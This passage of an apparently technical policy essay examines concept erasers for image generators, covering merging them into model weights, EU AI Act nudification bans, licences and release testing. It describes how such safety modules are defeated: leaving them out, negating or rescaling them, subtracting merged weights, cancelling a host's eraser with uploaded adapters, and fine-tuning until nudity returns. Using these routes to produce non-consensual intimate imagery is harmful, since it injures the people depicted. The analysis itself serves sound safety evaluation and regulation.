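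Jang and colleagues tested the method on eight image-recognition tasks with CLIP. Used alone, protected and ordinary adapters both averaged 88.1% accuracy, but at half strength or less, the protected adapters' accuracy collapsed while the ordinary ones' stayed fairly stable. The researchers then merged one adapter with seven unprotected ones by weighted addition, choosing the weighting that worked best. Average accuracy was 48.3% if the first adapter was ordinary and 23.1% if it was protected, compared with 42.5% for CLIP with no adapter. After further training on task data, accuracy averaged over several cases was 56.9% for the unprotected merged models and only 45.5% for the protected ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, merging a protected adapter with an ordinary one in equal parts turned correct answers to arithmetic problems into repeated symbols.

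These results are strong for the intended purpose, but Jang and colleagues define the scale as non-negative and did not test image generators. Extending the method to negation would take more than widening the range of scales, because the default weight 1/s is negative at s = −1. This would reverse the sign of the second term and reward the adapter for working at that scale.

The error L would need to change too. A high error means wrong answers for a classifier, but for an ESD eraser it means that the prediction is far from the erased target, which can happen when the picture shows more of the concept. Training an eraser to have a high error at negative scales could therefore produce a better amplifier. A developer would have to penalise something else, such as the quality of ordinary pictures, so that the negated eraser produces noise. In the earlier formula, the eraser would need a large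 even part E that ruins the picture at s = −1 and an odd part that cancels E at s = 1.

Even a successful version would have drawbacks. An eraser that works only at s = 1 could not run at the partial strengths SPM's gate sets, or at the double strength its developers recommend for artistic styles. Jang and colleagues also had to tune λ separately for each dataset, and each training step took 1.72 times as long as usual.

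The method also leaves the user free to set s = 0, the simplest choice. The term sΔW is then zero whatever the file contains, so the error returns to that of the base model, however high it climbs on either side of s = 1.

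## Merging the eraser into the weights

When the eraser is a separate file, users can choose its scale or leave it out. A developer can take away both options by merging the eraser into the base weights and distributing only the merged weights.

### From two files to one

Merging needs no training or images. The eraser's file holds two thin matrices, or two vectors for an SPM, for each layer it changes. The developer multiplies them to get the full-size change ΔW, chooses a scale s, and replaces W0 in the model file with W0 + sΔW. In the small layer from the first section, merging at s = 1 turns [[2, 0], [1, 1]] into [[1, 0], [1, 1]].

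Merging also removes the adapter's running cost. Twenty SPMs, for example, no longer double the generation time.

Merging takes more storage, however, because an SPM is a very small file and every merged release is a complete copy of the model. Ten erasers allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different selections, counting the empty one, and each would need its own copy. Merging therefore suits a developer with one policy for everybody, but it is much less suitable for the provider Lyu and colleagues had in mind, which picks different erasers for different countries.

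Merging can also lose some precision. Developers often distribute weights as 16-bit numbers, and the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Around 0.05, the gap is about 0.00003 in the half-precision format and 0.00024 in bfloat16, a format with a wider range but coarser steps. If an eraser changes such a weight by 0.0001, half precision stores the change as roughly 0.00009, while bfloat16 rounds the result back to the old value. A separate adapter largely avoids this problem because its numbers are small and so have much finer gaps.

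An eraser changes many weights at once, so the rounding errors may partly cancel out. A developer can check by generating each picture twice from the same starting noise, once with the eraser loaded and once with it merged. Storing the merged weights in 32 bits avoids nearly all of the rounding error but doubles the file size.

### Which erasers a developer can merge

Merging reproduces an eraser exactly, apart from rounding, if the eraser adds ΔWx to the layer's output with the same ΔW for every prompt and every part of the picture. A plain LoRA and an SPM without its gate both do this.

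With its gate, an SPM adds γΔWx to a layer's output, where γ depends on the prompt. Merged weights are the same for every prompt, so a developer who merges the SPM has to choose one γ. Suppose the gate would give 1 for a prompt that names the concept and 0.2 for an unrelated prompt, and both prompts produce the input (1, 2) in the small layer. The first output, which is 2 without the eraser, would be 1 for the forbidden prompt and 1.8 for the unrelated one. Merging at full strength gives 1 for both, so the output for the unrelated prompt changes five times as much as it would with the gate. Merging at 0.2 keeps that change as small as the gate would, but leaves the concept almost intact. The damage from a fixed strength should grow with the number of merged SPMs, because each one changes unrelated pictures a little.

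Lee, Lim and Chun, in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced GLoCE, an eraser that sets a separate strength for each patch of the picture. It is meant for prompts such as "A portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried", where the model should change one face and leave the other alone. If a layer produces the vector X for a patch, GLoCE replaces it with

[1 − γ(X)]X + γ(X)(P\*X + b\*)

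The matrix P\* removes the main components of the erased concept from X and projects the rest onto those of a replacement such as "a person". The vector b\* shifts the result towards the replacement's average. The gate is

γ(X) = σ(α(‖Vᵀ(X − β)‖² − κ))

where σ is the logistic function, β is the average vector for a general concept such as "a celebrity", and V holds the directions that distinguish the erased person from that average. The gate opens when the patch lies far enough along those directions to exceed the threshold κ, and α sets how abruptly it opens. Lee and colleagues calculate all these quantities from a few generated pictures, without training.

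No single matrix can reproduce the gated eraser, because γ(X) varies from patch to patch. If the gate were always fully open, only P\*X + b\* would remain, and a developer could merge that into the layer's weights and constant term.

Lee and colleagues measured what the gate contributes. They erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used 600 prompts that each named one erased and one retained celebrity. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a face detector recognised each of them.

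| Method | Erased celebrity recognised | Retained celebrity recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GLoCE | 1.2 | 95.2 |
| GLoCE without its gate | 0.7 | 74.8 |
| MACE | 9.5 | 81.8 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 20.7 |
| ESD-x | 17.2 | 13.2 |

Removing the gate lowered recognition of the retained celebrities by 20 percentage points and barely improved the erasure. This only roughly indicates how much other gated erasers would lose through merging, since SPM's gate responds to the whole prompt and not to patches. MACE, which was designed for merging, preserved more than the ungated GLoCE did but also left more of the target celebrities recognizable.

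A different obstacle applies to the erasers in *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023). *Receler* places a small extra network after each cross-attention layer and adds its output to the layer's. The extra networks have 0.37% as many parameters as the denoising network and are trained on ESD's target. A penalty discourages them from changing parts of the picture that don't show the concept, and training alternates with a search for prompts that bring the concept back.

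Small adapter networks of this type usually have a non-linear step between two matrices, and that step prevents merging. For example, an eraser might subtract max(0, x₁) from a layer's first output, where x₁ is the first input coordinate. It subtracts 1 for the input (1, 2) and nothing for (−1, −2). Reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of a matrix's output, so a matrix that subtracts 1 for the first input has to add 1 for the second, and no ΔW can match the eraser on both.

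A developer can still put GLoCE or Receler in the same download as the base weights and supply software that runs the eraser by default, so users don't need to find a second file. But the base weights in the download are unchanged, so anyone who controls the software can run the model without the eraser.

### Merging a hundred erasers with MACE

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to remove up to 100 concepts from one set of weights. Its first step deals with the words around a concept's name, which absorb some of the name's meaning because the text encoder mixes information between words. Stable Diffusion can still draw a puppy after the researchers replace the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt. MACE therefore adjusts the cross-attention weights so that the words around "airplane", for example, have the same effect as they would around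 a substitute such as "sky".

It then trains one LoRA for each concept. The model generates eight pictures of the concept, and 50 training steps reduce the attention between the relevant part of each picture and the concept's name. Lu and colleagues concentrate this training on the later steps of generation. In the early steps, every face is the same vague outline, so an eraser for Bill Clinton that acted then could also change pictures of Bill Murray.

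The last step merges the LoRAs. The simplest way is to add a weighted average of them to the weights, but Lu and colleagues found that the erasers then interfere with each other. Instead they look for the matrix W\* that minimises

Σ‖W\*e − (W′ + ΔW_i)e‖² + λΣ‖W\*p − W0p‖²

Here W′ is the matrix after the first step. The first sum covers text vectors e from prompts for the erased concepts, each paired with the LoRA ΔW_i for its own concept. The second sum covers text vectors p that the model should treat as before, and λ sets their importance. This is a least-squares problem, as in linear regression, so a formula gives the solution without further training.

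For example, this can repair an eraser's side effects in a layer with two inputs, one output and weights (1, 1). An erased name gives the input (1, 1) and a retained name gives (0, 1), so the outputs are 2 and 1. An eraser that changes the weights by (0, −2) lowers the erased name's output to 0, but also changes the retained name's output from 1 to −1. The weights (−1, 1) satisfy both sums exactly, giving 0 for the erased name and 1 for the retained name.

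The repair covers only the inputs the developer lists. For the input (1, 0), which appears in neither sum, the original weights and the plain eraser both give 1, but the repaired weights give −1. By default, Lu and colleagues estimate what to preserve using MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs, which should cover common subjects better than obscure ones.

They tested the steps by erasing 100 celebrities and keeping 100 others. A detector had recognised each of the 200 in more than 99% of the original model's pictures of that person. The table gives the recognition rates after erasure, in percent.

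| Version of MACE | Erased celebrities | Retained celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| First step only | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| LoRAs merged by weighted average | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| LoRAs merged by least squares | 18.7 | 61.8 |
| Least squares, with training on later steps | 4.3 | 84.6 |

Averaging shrinks each of the 100 erasers but still erased too much, possibly because the erasers have a component in common. If every LoRA changes one direction specific to its celebrity and another that all celebrities share, averaging reduces each specific change to a hundredth but leaves the shared change at full strength. The shared change would also damage images of the celebrities the developer wanted to keep. Least squares raised the recognition rate for those celebrities by about 30 percentage points, and training on the later steps added another 23.

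The full method still lost about 15 percentage points on the retained celebrities. After Lu and colleagues erased 100 artistic styles, pictures generated from everyday captions also matched those captions less closely, with the CLIP score falling from 31.3 to 29.5. The pictures looked no less realistic as a group, and their FID improved slightly, from 14.0 to 12.7. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that overall performance declined as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and that this could be a problem for anyone who wants to erase thousands of concepts.

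### Generators that share weights between words and pictures

MACE edits cross-attention layers, which some newer generators lack. Z-Image Turbo and HunyuanImage-3.0 put the prompt's words and the picture's patches into one sequence and process both with the same weights. According to *Z-Erase*, training an eraser directly on these shared weights reduces the pictures to noise, even if the eraser changes only one layer.

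*Z-Erase* avoids this by applying the eraser's change only to the words, which pass through W0 + ΔW, while the picture patches still pass through W0. With one eraser for nudity, the number of body parts detected on the I2P prompts fell from 649 to 161, while the FID on everyday captions rose only from 26.3 to 26.5.

This design rules out ordinary merging. If a developer stored only W0 + ΔW, the change would apply to the picture patches too. The developer could store both matrices and supply software that uses the right one for each part of the sequence, but the release would then contain W0 in full.

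*Z-Erase* does merge erasers with one another. It averages N separately trained LoRAs into a single adapter, giving each a weight of 1/N, because weights that add up to more than 1 often led to excessive erasure or the loss of general knowledge. (Averaging would not work with adapters protected by TRAP², which fail when someone rescales them.)

Small weights carry the opposite risk, that concepts are only partly erased. By the linear estimate used for negation, an eraser at scale s leaves a concept's name with 1 − s(1 + η) times its original effect on the prediction. *Z-Erase* trains with η = 2, and averaging n erasers gives each a scale of 1/n. If the erasers don't affect each other's concepts, averaging three leaves each name with 1 − 3/3 = 0 of its effect, so it acts like an empty prompt. Averaging ten leaves 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, or 70% of the effect. The paper's sample pictures show several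 concepts disappearing together, but they come without success rates, so it is unclear how many erasers a developer can average before the concepts return.

### Three ways to release a merged model

**The base weights and the eraser are both public.** A user who knows the scale at which the developer merged the eraser can subtract it from the merged weights. In the small layer, [[1, 0], [1, 1]] − [[−1, 0], [0, 0]] gives back [[2, 0], [1, 1]], apart from any rounding. With MACE, subtracting the separate LoRAs would not recover W0, because W\* is not W0 plus their sum. This matters little in practice, since the user can download W0 again. This case would apply to anyone who merged the published SPMs into Stable Diffusion.

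**The base weights are public and the eraser is private.** Downloading the base weights is still enough to avoid the erasure, as it was with ESD's edited weights. Lu and colleagues also edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 in their experiments with MACE, so those experiments fall under this case or the previous one.

Keeping the eraser file private doesn't keep the eraser secret either, because subtracting the base weights from the merged weights gives the eraser's change. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing the two can also reveal which concepts the developer erased. If the developer erased private individuals at their request, the release could expose who asked for protection.

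If the developer has never released the base weights, merging adds real protection. Users have no original weights to download and no known change to subtract, so neither method works directly.

To keep users from undoing the merge, the developer also has to withhold the eraser. If the developer publishes it later, perhaps so that others can use it on related models, users can subtract it from the merged weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) reports that the original weights of a secret base model can be recovered from several LoRA-tuned releases made from it. A developer who relies on secrecy should therefore avoid publishing a differently merged model for each country.

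Even if the base model's weights are secret, the erased concept can return when users train the model further. Kim and colleagues' remedy is to detach the eraser during training, which users can't do once it is merged. A developer who expects users to train their own adapters therefore has to choose between an eraser that users can detach for safer training and one that they cannot simply leave out.

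### Whom merging restrains

When the base weights are public, merging restrains users who keep the default model, which can be a large group. In the earlier example, only a tenth of the requests for nudity ran with the SPM eraser loaded, so the eraser stopped 8.5% of all such requests. If a merged model became the default, handled nine tenths of the requests and blocked them at the same rate, it would stop 76.8%. The remaining tenth would probably include requests from the people most determined to get the concept, since they have the most reason to look for the original weights.

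Merging also makes it harder for users with a legitimate reason to leave out just one eraser. An illustrator of anatomy textbooks might want to drop the nudity eraser but keep those for living artists' styles. This takes one change of settings when the erasers are separate files, but with a merged model the illustrator has to go back to the base weights, which have none of the erasers, and then find separate versions of the ones worth keeping.

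The other group that merging restrains is developers who would forget to load a separate file or not know they needed one. A merged eraser takes effect in any program that can run the model. A developer who builds an app on the merged weights gets the eraser without configuring anything, and so do the app's users, who may never learn which model the app runs.

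## What laws, licences and safety claims can require

Developers can say their model has a "safety module" whether they merge an eraser into the model, offer it as a separate download or load it on a server. The phrase can mean that an eraser is available, that it runs by default, that a host enforces it, or that the distributed weights lack the capability. Anyone who relies on the phrase needs to know which meaning the developer intends.

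### Four claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Anyone who wants the eraser can load it | Results with the eraser loaded, for a named base model and scale |
| On by default | The software loads the eraser unless someone changes a setting | A fresh installation of each program, run with its settings untouched |
| Enforced by a host | No request can remove, weaken or cancel the eraser | Attempts to do so through every field of a request, and proof that the host loads it for all customers |
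| Absent from the weights | The files that people receive cannot produce the concept without a stated amount of further training | Proof that the original weights are not public, and results after that training |

The easiest claim to support is that an eraser is available. Any reported results have to include the base model and the adapter's scale, because the SPM adapter for erasing nudity needed double strength on DreamShaper.

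A tester can check directly whether an eraser loads by default, because a generator gives the same picture whenever the prompt, settings and starting noise are the same. The tester makes some pictures with a fresh installation, then repeats them with the eraser loaded and again without it. If the eraser loads by default, the first set should match the second, apart from rounding. The test has to cover every program that people use, since a safeguard can run in one and be missing from another, as happened with the first Stable Diffusion's image filter.

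A host can truthfully say that it loads an eraser on every request even if it also accepts an uploaded adapter that cancels the eraser. To check that the eraser is enforced, testers therefore need to vary the adapter list, the adapter scales and the reference images as well as the prompt.

A claim that a model's weights lack a capability is hard to defend unless it states how much effort to add that capability was considered, because further training can teach a model even a concept it has never seen. A developer could defend a narrower claim, for example that no more than 2% of pictures show the concept after 1,000 steps of training on harmless pictures. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) shows that a guarantee about a model's fixed internal representations does not cover a release whose weights users can edit.

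### The wording of the EU bans

Since 2 December 2026, the legality of some image generators in the European Union has depended partly on their safeguards, under a ban added to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain a ban of this kind, and the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026.

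The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about three million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 "nudification" sites, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, and found that they drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month on average. These figures come from 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

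The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two practices to those that Article 5 of the AI Act bans outright. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence for people who act with legal authority. Both points apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

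A new paragraph, 1a, then narrows the ban for providers. Let I mean that such material is the system's intended purpose. Let F mean that the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". Let S mean that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards, which reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people observe or report. The ban applies to a provider if

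I or (F and not S)

A nudification app meets condition I, so it is banned even with an eraser unless it obtains consent from the people in the pictures. A general-purpose generator will usually not meet condition I, but its provider must still show either that people cannot foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without substantial changes, or that the safeguards are good enough. The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted by 444, also reads the ban as covering everyday image generators that meet neither requirement.

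The ban's scope differs from that of any eraser in this field. It does not cover artists' styles, copyrighted characters or nude images of no identifiable person, although a nudity eraser suppresses the last of these too. It does cover the manipulation of existing photographs, whereas the tests on I2P use only text prompts and count exposed body parts without checking whether the person is recognisable. SPM's result on those prompts is therefore weak evidence about whether it would prevent the images the ban covers. A provider would need to test with photographs of consenting volunteers.

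### Whether an eraser is an adequate safeguard

In recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the articles, the European Parliament and Council give examples of possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, filters on finished content, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. Concept erasure is not among them, but the list is open-ended and erasure would fit it easily.

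Under the same recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers have to allow for foreseeable ways round them that need no significant technical modification. (Recitals do not bind on their own, as the online guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but courts and authorities read the articles in their light.)

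If a company publishes a generator that readily produces the forbidden pictures and supplies a nudity eraser as a separate file, users can foreseeably leave the eraser out. Doing so modifies nothing, because the base weights run as published. On a plain reading, this eraser cannot be the safeguard that keeps the generator legal. Loading it by default would help people who never touch the settings, but turning it off or changing its scale to 0.2 or −1 is hardly a significant technical modification either.

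A host that enforces the eraser has a much better argument, provided it also deals with evasive prompts and uploaded adapters. It can also meet the duty to correct misuse quickly, because an SPM trains in little more than an hour. After a complaint, the host could have a new eraser running on several models within a day.

Merging the eraser into the model raises a harder question if the developer has never released the base weights, because users then have to train the model to get the concept back. The outcome may depend on whether an hour of LoRA training counts as significant technical modification. Training changes the weights and takes some skill, but hobbyists do it routinely, companies sell it as a service, and Kim and colleagues found that it can bring nudity back even when every training picture is harmless. The article sets no threshold in hours, steps or money. I expect a court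 would find it hard to call training significant when the user only wanted a cartoon style.

A company could also merge an eraser into a public base model and distribute the result. The ban applies to each system that a provider places on the market, so the merged version might be lawful even though anyone can still download the original from someone else. If the company also kept offering the original, it would have to justify that release separately.

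### Open releases and the people who run them

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. The new recital mentions open-source releases only once, where the European Parliament and Council write that corrective measures have to be reasonable for the system, taking into account its release and distribution strategy. This is realistic because a developer can publish a corrected model but cannot correct the copies people already have.

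The sentence concerns correction after someone has got round a safeguard. For prevention, the recital requires only in general terms that measures be reasonable for the specific system. Open-weight developers can filter training data or merge an eraser before they publish, and the recital itself gives data cleaning as an example. I find this more persuasive than the argument a developer might make that an optional eraser is all anyone can reasonably ask of an open release. However, Creţu and colleagues' results suggest that filtering would not stop a user who trains the model further.

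The AI Act also leaves some doubt about what counts as an AI system. It treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. A download that includes software for making pictures looks like a system. A bare file of weights is less clearly one, and a LoRA that cannot generate images by itself is even less clearly one. Someone who builds an app from these parts and offers it to others would be the provider of a system and would need their own safeguards.

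The ban applies to deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use a system under their own authority, only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material. Slaughter and May, another law firm, describe an earlier draft by the Parliament that exempted both developers and users who had effective safety measures. The final version does not exempt deployers for having such measures. A publisher may run a generator without an eraser to illustrate an anatomy textbook, and accidental generation is not a breach. A deployer who makes fake nudes of a colleague breaks the ban whether or not an eraser was loaded.

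The EU AI Act's bans don't require anyone to load an eraser for a lawful use, and leaving one out is not an offence in itself. They also don't cover everyone who might leave one out for a bad reason, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. That describes most people who run a generator on a home computer. Criminal law may still apply to what they make, and the European Parliament and Council expressly leave such prosecutions open.

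### Who enforces the bans

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement of the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The lower of the two limits applies to small and medium-sized firms and those that have just outgrown that category, so such a firm with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €7 million. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, which gives the person in a fake picture a remedy that no eraser provides.

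According to Cuatrecasas, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms, with some exceptions. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's open model would normally answer to a national authority.

The AI Office can make a commitment binding if a company under investigation offers one, and this power seems particularly useful for removable erasers. A host could offer to load a given eraser on every request at a fixed scale. Once the Office made that commitment binding, setting the scale to 0 would break a legal obligation. The Office can also request information and carry out inspections, so it could examine the server's configuration instead of inferring it from generated images.

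The Commission's first reported steps concerned the distribution of nudification apps. On the day the ban began, it used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps on their services. None of the four is mainly a site for sharing model weights or adapters. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian news report, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, warning that the Commission will hold providers to account if they do too little.

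How the bans apply to open weights is far from settled. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms the starting date, and on the same day the Commission published draft guidelines, with comments open until 8 January 2027. The final version will probably not settle the question, because the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

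Britain has instead created criminal offences for making and supplying the tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is police guidance on these offences, which cover tools that create or share fake intimate images. Because the offences cover supply, they could affect people who distribute models as well as those who use them. An adapter trained to undress people in photographs needs a base model to work, but it would still be a much more obvious candidate than a general image generator without its eraser loaded.

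### Licences, site rules and voluntary commitments

A developer's licence could require anyone running a generator to use its otherwise optional eraser or an equivalent filter. Recital 12 includes usage restrictions among its safeguards, so such a clause might help the developer comply with the EU ban, but only to the extent that users can be shown to obey it.

As a rule, only the party that granted the licence can enforce it. A painter whose style the eraser protects, or a person whose face appears in a fake nude, usually hasn't signed the contract and so cannot sue under it. The developer also has to discover the breach, and cannot tell from a single picture what scale the eraser was set to. With a public app, the developer can request the erased concept a few dozen times and check the results, but it cannot see private use on a home computer. The clause therefore has most force against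 businesses, which risk public losses if they breach it.

Adapters make such clauses harder to enforce because users can combine them. Jang and colleagues describe a "governance gap" in which people can recombine released weights into mixtures that get round safety or licence terms, and merging can hide where the parts came from. If someone takes a licensed model with an eraser merged into it, averages it with two other derivatives and shares the result, the eraser runs at a third of its strength and the next user may never see the licence. A stricter licence on a new release also does not cover copies that people obtained under an earlier, looser one.

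Sites that distribute adapters can act more directly, because they can refuse or remove a file without going to court. But they can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, as happened with the models of real people that CivitAI banned.

A site rule could still help with accidents like the one in Kim and colleagues' sneaker test, where training with an eraser attached made an adapter more likely to produce harmful images when used without the eraser. A site could require uploaders to state which eraser, if any, they had loaded during training, and could test each new adapter on a few hundred fixed prompts before listing it. Disclosure would be less reliable if uploaders didn't know or lied, so the site has reason to run the tests itself.

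Voluntary commitments are a weaker constraint. In 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human published *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a set of principles for preventing child sexual abuse. A company that adopts such principles and then ignores them risks its reputation, but a victim cannot enforce them in court as the EU ban allows. The principles can still influence what a regulator regards as the state of the art. If most developers already test their models for child safety before release, a provider that skips the test will find it harder to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

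### The case for and against optional modules

Lyu and colleagues argue that separate erasers adapt easily to new laws and new models. They also present SPM as one layer of protection, to be combined with data filtering, prompt checks and screening of finished pictures. This answers part of the criticism, since an eraser that stops most accidental nudity is useful even if a filter has to catch the rest.

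The EU text offers a further argument for keeping erasers removable, because consent can determine whether the same kind of picture is lawful. The European Parliament and Council mention applications for trying on clothes, anatomical simulations and mammograms as legitimate uses when the person depicted agrees, and they allow for medical emergencies in which a patient cannot consent. An eraser has no information about consent, so if a developer merges a nudity eraser into the only available model, it hinders hospitals as well as abusers. If the eraser is a separate file, a hospital can leave it out and use its own controls on access and consent instead.

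A removable eraser can lead to misleading safety claims even when nobody lies. A provider can publish the eraser, report its results at s = 1, and let readers assume that those results describe the model itself. For example, the provider might state on the model page that a safety module reduces nudity by 85%. A customer could copy that figure into a risk assessment, and a year later nobody might remember that it applies only when the eraser, a separate file, is loaded.

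If regulators gave a removable eraser such as an SPM the same credit as retraining on filtered data, few companies would pay for the retraining. Retraining Stable Diffusion this way took about 125,000 times as many GPU-hours as training one SPM, but users could not avoid its effects simply by choosing not to load an adapter. In February, a coalition led by the children's online rights group 5Rights asked for a duty on providers to prevent sexualised content, and an eraser that users may decline does not meet that demand.

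The defenders can reply that the fault lies in the description and that an honest label would fix it. That seems right for willing users, schools and hosts, who need a good eraser and lose nothing if its page says it is optional. But a more accurate label does not protect the person depicted in an image, so the two sides are partly concerned with different people. An optional eraser should be credited as a tool for whoever controls the generator, but not as a restraint on users who hold the base weights. I see no reason why a developer could not publish both optional erasers and safeguards meant to restrain users, and report them separately.

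### What a release test should report

To avoid misleading users, a label must report test results for more than one way of running the eraser. The table lists the minimum results to report. Its examples come from Kim and colleagues' ESD nudity eraser on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and show the percentage of pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts.

| Condition | Example result, % |
|---|---|
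| Loaded, s = 1 | 4.5 |
| Omitted, s = 0 | 56.5 |
| Negated, s = −1 | To be measured |
| Rescaled, s = 0.5 and s = 2 | To be measured |
| After harmless training with the eraser attached | 25.3 |
| After harmless training with the eraser detached, then reattached | 8.5 |

(The training pictures were the Danbooru illustrations.)

Which figure belongs in the headline depends on what users can do. If 𝒜 is the set of conditions open to them and p(a) is the rate of unwanted pictures under condition a, the figure for a user who wants the concept is

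p_max = max p(a), for a in 𝒜

The headline figure for the same eraser depends on what users can change. If a host fixes the scale and accepts no user adapters, the eraser is always loaded and the figure is 4.5%. If the developer merges the eraser into the base model and keeps the separate base and eraser files private, users can still train on top of the merged model, and the figure rises to 25.3%. If the base weights are open, users can leave the eraser out, so the figure is at least 56.5%, and negating the eraser might push it higher.

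For users who don't seek the concept, an average is more informative. If a share u(a) of pictures comes from condition a, and the rate under that condition is p(a), the overall rate is Σu(a)p(a). For example, if 90% of pictures from these prompts come from a program that loads the eraser and the rest come from the base weights, the overall rate is 0.9 × 4.5% + 0.1 × 56.5% = 9.7%. Open-weight developers seldom know these shares, and those who don't should leave the average out.

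Each condition should use the same prompts and starting noise. Some prompts should be unrelated to the concept, to test whether negating the adapter or rescaling it carelessly adds the concept to harmless pictures. It is unsafe to test only at s = 1 and assume the results hold at other strengths, because Jang and colleagues demonstrate adapters that score as well as ordinary ones at full strength but collapse at half strength.

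The number of pictures matters more than it might seem. If a tester generates n independent pictures and none shows the concept, the true rate could still be as high as p, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

with 95% confidence. A clean run of 300 pictures only rules out rates above about 1%, which would still allow 10,000 failures in a million requests. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 clean pictures. The table has seven conditions, counting the two rescaled ones separately, so a full test at that size needs 21,000 pictures. At three seconds each, that is 17.5 hours on one GPU, plus the time for further training. It is a lot more than training an SPM takes, but any company that can release an image generator can afford it.

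Testing an erasure after one run of further training is not enough, because the concept can begin to return within 20 steps or come back gradually over a long run. The developer should publish how often the concept appears after several different numbers of steps, with the training pictures and settings, so that readers can see how much effort it takes to undo the erasure. People should also check a sample of the detector's decisions.

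The report also needs figures on how the eraser affects lawful pictures. If a nudity eraser spoils harmless pictures too, legitimate users will be tempted not to load it, and each user who leaves it out reduces the share of pictures it covers.

Testing for child sexual abuse material needs special care because generating it is a crime in many places, even for research. The European Parliament and Council list red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, among the legitimate activities that a legal defence under national law can cover. Before starting, testers have to confirm that their country has this defence. If it doesn't, the only safe choice is to test with a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did, and the developer should say that the result is indirect.

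Finally, the developer should publish a fingerprint of each file tested: the base weights, the eraser, and any program that sets the eraser's scale or gate. Customers can then check that the test results apply to the files they have. If the developer replaces any of those files, the test has to be run again.
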